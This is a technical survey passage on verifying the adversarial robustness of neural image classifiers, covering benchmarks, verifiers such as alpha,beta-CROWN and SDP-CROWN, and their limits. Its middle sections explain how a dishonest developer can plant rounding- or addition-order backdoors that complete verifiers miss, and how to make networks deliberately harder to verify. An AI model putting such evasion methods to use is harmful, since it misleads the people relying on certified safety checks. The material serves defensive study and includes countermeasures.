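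Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark built with Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs without changing its outputs. This makes verification harder but leaves the true robust accuracy the same. A developer could do this deliberately to avoid an exact check. Large logits don't cause this difficulty, because multiplying a layer's weights and biases by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of its bounds and so doesn't create undecided ReLUs.

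### What current verifiers can handle

The leading verifier is $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked it first among seven tools, and it came first again in 2026, among 13. Like the MIP solver, it uses branch and bound, but it doesn't solve a linear program for every case. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and combines these lines, layer by layer, into one linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. The lowest value of this function over the $\epsilon$-ball is easy to compute, and graphics processors can compute it for many cases at once.

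The lower line for each ReLU can have any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so a vanishing gradient here could leave the bound loose but couldn't produce a false proof.

The 2026 competition included image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and one ImageNet network with 138 million. These sizes are a poor guide to what a verifier can do on an ordinary test set, because the tasks were specially chosen. Some tasks for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the benchmark's organisers made the tasks harder by removing images that a basic method could prove robust.

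A new benchmark gives a better estimate of how often verification still fails to reach an answer. Kaulen trained six networks with recent certified training methods and ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. The last column of the table adds the unsettled images to the certified ones to give the highest possible value of the true robust accuracy.

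| Images and radius | Network | Certified robust accuracy | Unsettled | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
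| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first two rows, the standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust. All six networks had training designed to make verification easier, so verification would probably leave more images unsettled for networks without such training.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, BaVerLy, saves time by verifying several images together. It groups images of the same class that activate similar units, analyses each image separately up to an intermediate layer, and then uses one mixed-integer program to cover the whole group. If the proof fails, the solver identifies one image that may not be robust. BaVerLy checks that image alone and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying images one by one, and up to 4.1 times faster,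 which cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6. Verification still takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Bounds for networks that are too large

When an exact answer would take too long, an incomplete verifier can still prove some images robust. Combined with an attack, it gives a range that must contain the true robust accuracy. The lower end of that range doesn't depend on whether the attack had a usable gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

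The range can be wide. Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact results with the best earlier bounds from incomplete verifiers on the same MNIST networks.

| Network | Radius | Adversarial error found by PGD | Exact error | Upper bound from an incomplete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Two hidden layers, PGD training | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
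| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD came closer to the exact error in every row. But the networks in the table had usable gradients, and PGD could have done far worse on a network that masks them.

Incomplete verifiers were looser still on networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues computed minimum adversarial distortions for 100 MNIST images on several small networks of this kind. Under the maximum norm, the best lower bound that incomplete verifiers certified was less than half the true distance, and the gap grew as the networks became deeper.

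The norm also affects how loose the bounds are. Many fast verifiers track a separate range for each unit, which suits the maximum norm because each pixel can change independently. Under the Euclidean norm, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. A verifier that doesn't account for this must cover a box around the Euclidean ball, and the corners of the box are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the image as the attacker can go, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.

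Take an invented network with two inputs and the margin

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2).$$

The original input is $(0, 0)$ and the Euclidean radius is 1. The worst perturbation sets both inputs to 0.707, which leaves a margin of 0.086, so the network is robust. A verifier that only knows that each input lies between $-1$ and 1 can use the bound $\max(0, x) \le (x+1)/2$. This gives

$$m(x) \ge 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2),$$

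whose lowest value in the ball is $-0.207$. The proof fails.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slopes of such a bound but uses semidefinite programming to derive a better constant for the Euclidean ball. In this example the constant rises from 0.5 to 0.793, and the lowest value becomes 0.086, which is exact. The method adds only one parameter per layer, so it works on networks too large for ordinary semidefinite programming. The table gives results on 200 images per network. $\beta$-CROWN is one of the branch-and-bound methods behind $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN.

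| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Proved by SDP-CROWN | Proved by $\beta$-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 5.0% |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | 84.0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| Small fully connected, MNIST | 54.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters. Its true robust accuracy on those 200 images is between 63.5% and 72.5%. For the small network, a much slower semidefinite method, which took about 0.3 hours per image, proved 53% robust accuracy, leaving a gap of one point. Chiu and colleagues trained all these networks to limit how fast their outputs can change, so ordinary networks would probably have wider gaps.

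### Rounding in the verified network

A verifier usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but both the deployed network and the solver use rounded numbers. The same rounding that can reduce an attack's gradient to zero can also lead a verifier to a false proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found adversarial examples for images that MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' software, had proved robust. Their method has three steps:

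1. Take an image that MIPVerify has proved robust and dim it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the solver to find a perturbed version of the dimmed image whose margin is almost zero.
3. Change small patches of pixels at random by up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$, keep the changes that lower the margin on the deployed network, and stop if the margin becomes negative.

The experiment covered 32 MNIST images, 32 CIFAR-10 images and five implementations of the same network, which add and multiply numbers in different orders. Depending on the implementation, the attack succeeded on 1 to 7 of the MNIST images and 6 to 25 of the CIFAR-10 images. The highest counts came from Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

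These failures occur only when an image's worst margin is extremely close to zero, so the attack has to construct such an image. Ordinary test images will rarely be that close, so rounding should have little effect on the measured accuracy of a network that was not built to fool the verifier.

A dishonest developer can do much more damage. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a switch from a sum that depends on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{54} + 1$ rounds to $2^{54}$, so

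$$2^{54} + 1 - 2^{54} = 0, \qquad \text{but} \qquad 2^{54} - 2^{54} + 1 = 1.$$

The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The solver loses the 1 to rounding, so it treats the switch as permanently off.

Zombori and colleagues connected this switch to the top-left pixel of an MNIST classifier. If that pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network moves every prediction to the next digit. The pixel is black in every MNIST image, so a perturbation within a radius of 0.1 can always trigger the switch. The true adversarial error is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The very large weights make the simplest version easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread the weights over 20 or 50 extra layers of a small test network. MIPVerify still missed the switch almost every time.

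PGD with random starts should find this particular backdoor, because about one uniform start in four puts the pixel above 0.05. It would only need to run the deployed network, without computing a gradient. A backdoor that required a precise pattern across many pixels would be much harder to hit by chance.

Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. The two huge weights then differ by far more than 1 instead of cancelling. In about half of cases, this turns the switch off permanently. In the other half, the backdoor still works, but in their test the verifier detected it for 98.3% of images. The same change left the original network's accuracy at 98.11% and its adversarial error at 4.38%, which supports the view that rounding matters little in an ordinary network.

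The defence doesn't solve the general problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish a proof about a network computed in real-number arithmetic from a proof about the deployed network. In an MNIST network, they planted backdoors that depend on numerical precision or on the order of addition. With one backdoor, accuracy was 98.11% in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit. With another, accuracy on a graphics processor rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when images were processed ten at a time instead of one at a time.

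Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and $\beta$-CROWN, in ten configurations. Every configuration detected the easiest order-based backdoor but missed at least some cases of both the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based one. The hardest order-based backdoor never activated in the eight environments where they ran it, although a different order of addition would activate it.

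More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the verifier would still be checking a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs. It could instead match the deployed network's exact precision, rounding and order of operations, but many systems change the order from run to run. Jia and Rinard suggest two other approaches. The verifier could add an allowance for rounding error to every unit, though this makes the verification problem harder. Or the network could use values spaced so coarsely that rounding removes all numerical differences between implementations. Binarised networks already come close to this.

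### Testing the verifier

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. A wrong proof of robustness is hard to notice because it comes with no example to test.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) reveals this kind of error by training networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying most other nearby inputs correctly. Attacks fail to find these planted counterexamples, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it completes must be wrong because a counterexample exists. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

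The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which one is right. If no tool finds a counterexample and the benchmark has no known answer, a false proof earns full points.

Rounding complicates this check too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output violates the constraints by at most $10^{-4}$ still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

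Some tools in the competition don't always provide a proof. SobolBox, for example, can declare a property true after sampling and optimisation fail to find a violation, and its developer acknowledges that this is not a sound guarantee. As with a failed attack, the search may have missed a violation.

### What a proof covers

Even a correct proof for a correctly modelled network covers only one image, one norm and one radius. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that verifying a test set gives no guarantee for new images. The test-set result is only an estimate for new images, subject to sampling error. SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of Chiu and colleagues' 200 CIFAR-10 images robust. If those images were a random sample, the share it could prove robust among new images might be about 7 points higher or lower.

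Whether a network is robust can depend on the norm used to measure changes to its input. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, resisted maximum-norm attacks but had almost no robustness at a Euclidean radius of 2. Neither norm describes a sticker on a road sign, which can greatly change a small area and leaves the rest unchanged.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, model this threat by dividing the image into $m$ blocks and letting the attacker change $k$ of them, each by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$. Choosing the blocks makes the problem combinatorial, so they instead allow changes to any block as long as the distances add up to no more than $k\epsilon$. This includes every attack in the original model, so a proof of robustness still holds for that model.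 On an adversarially trained network, their method proved 91% of the samples robust, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. However, the blocks are fixed and don't overlap, so a small sticker across the corner where four blocks meet counts as a change to all four.

Results from small networks may not carry over to large ones either. Researchers can compare attacks with exact answers only when the solver finishes, which favours networks with few undecided ReLUs. The small errors of Marro and Lombardi's combined attacks are therefore weak evidence about much larger networks. A standard combination of attacks failed badly on one of these, Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble.
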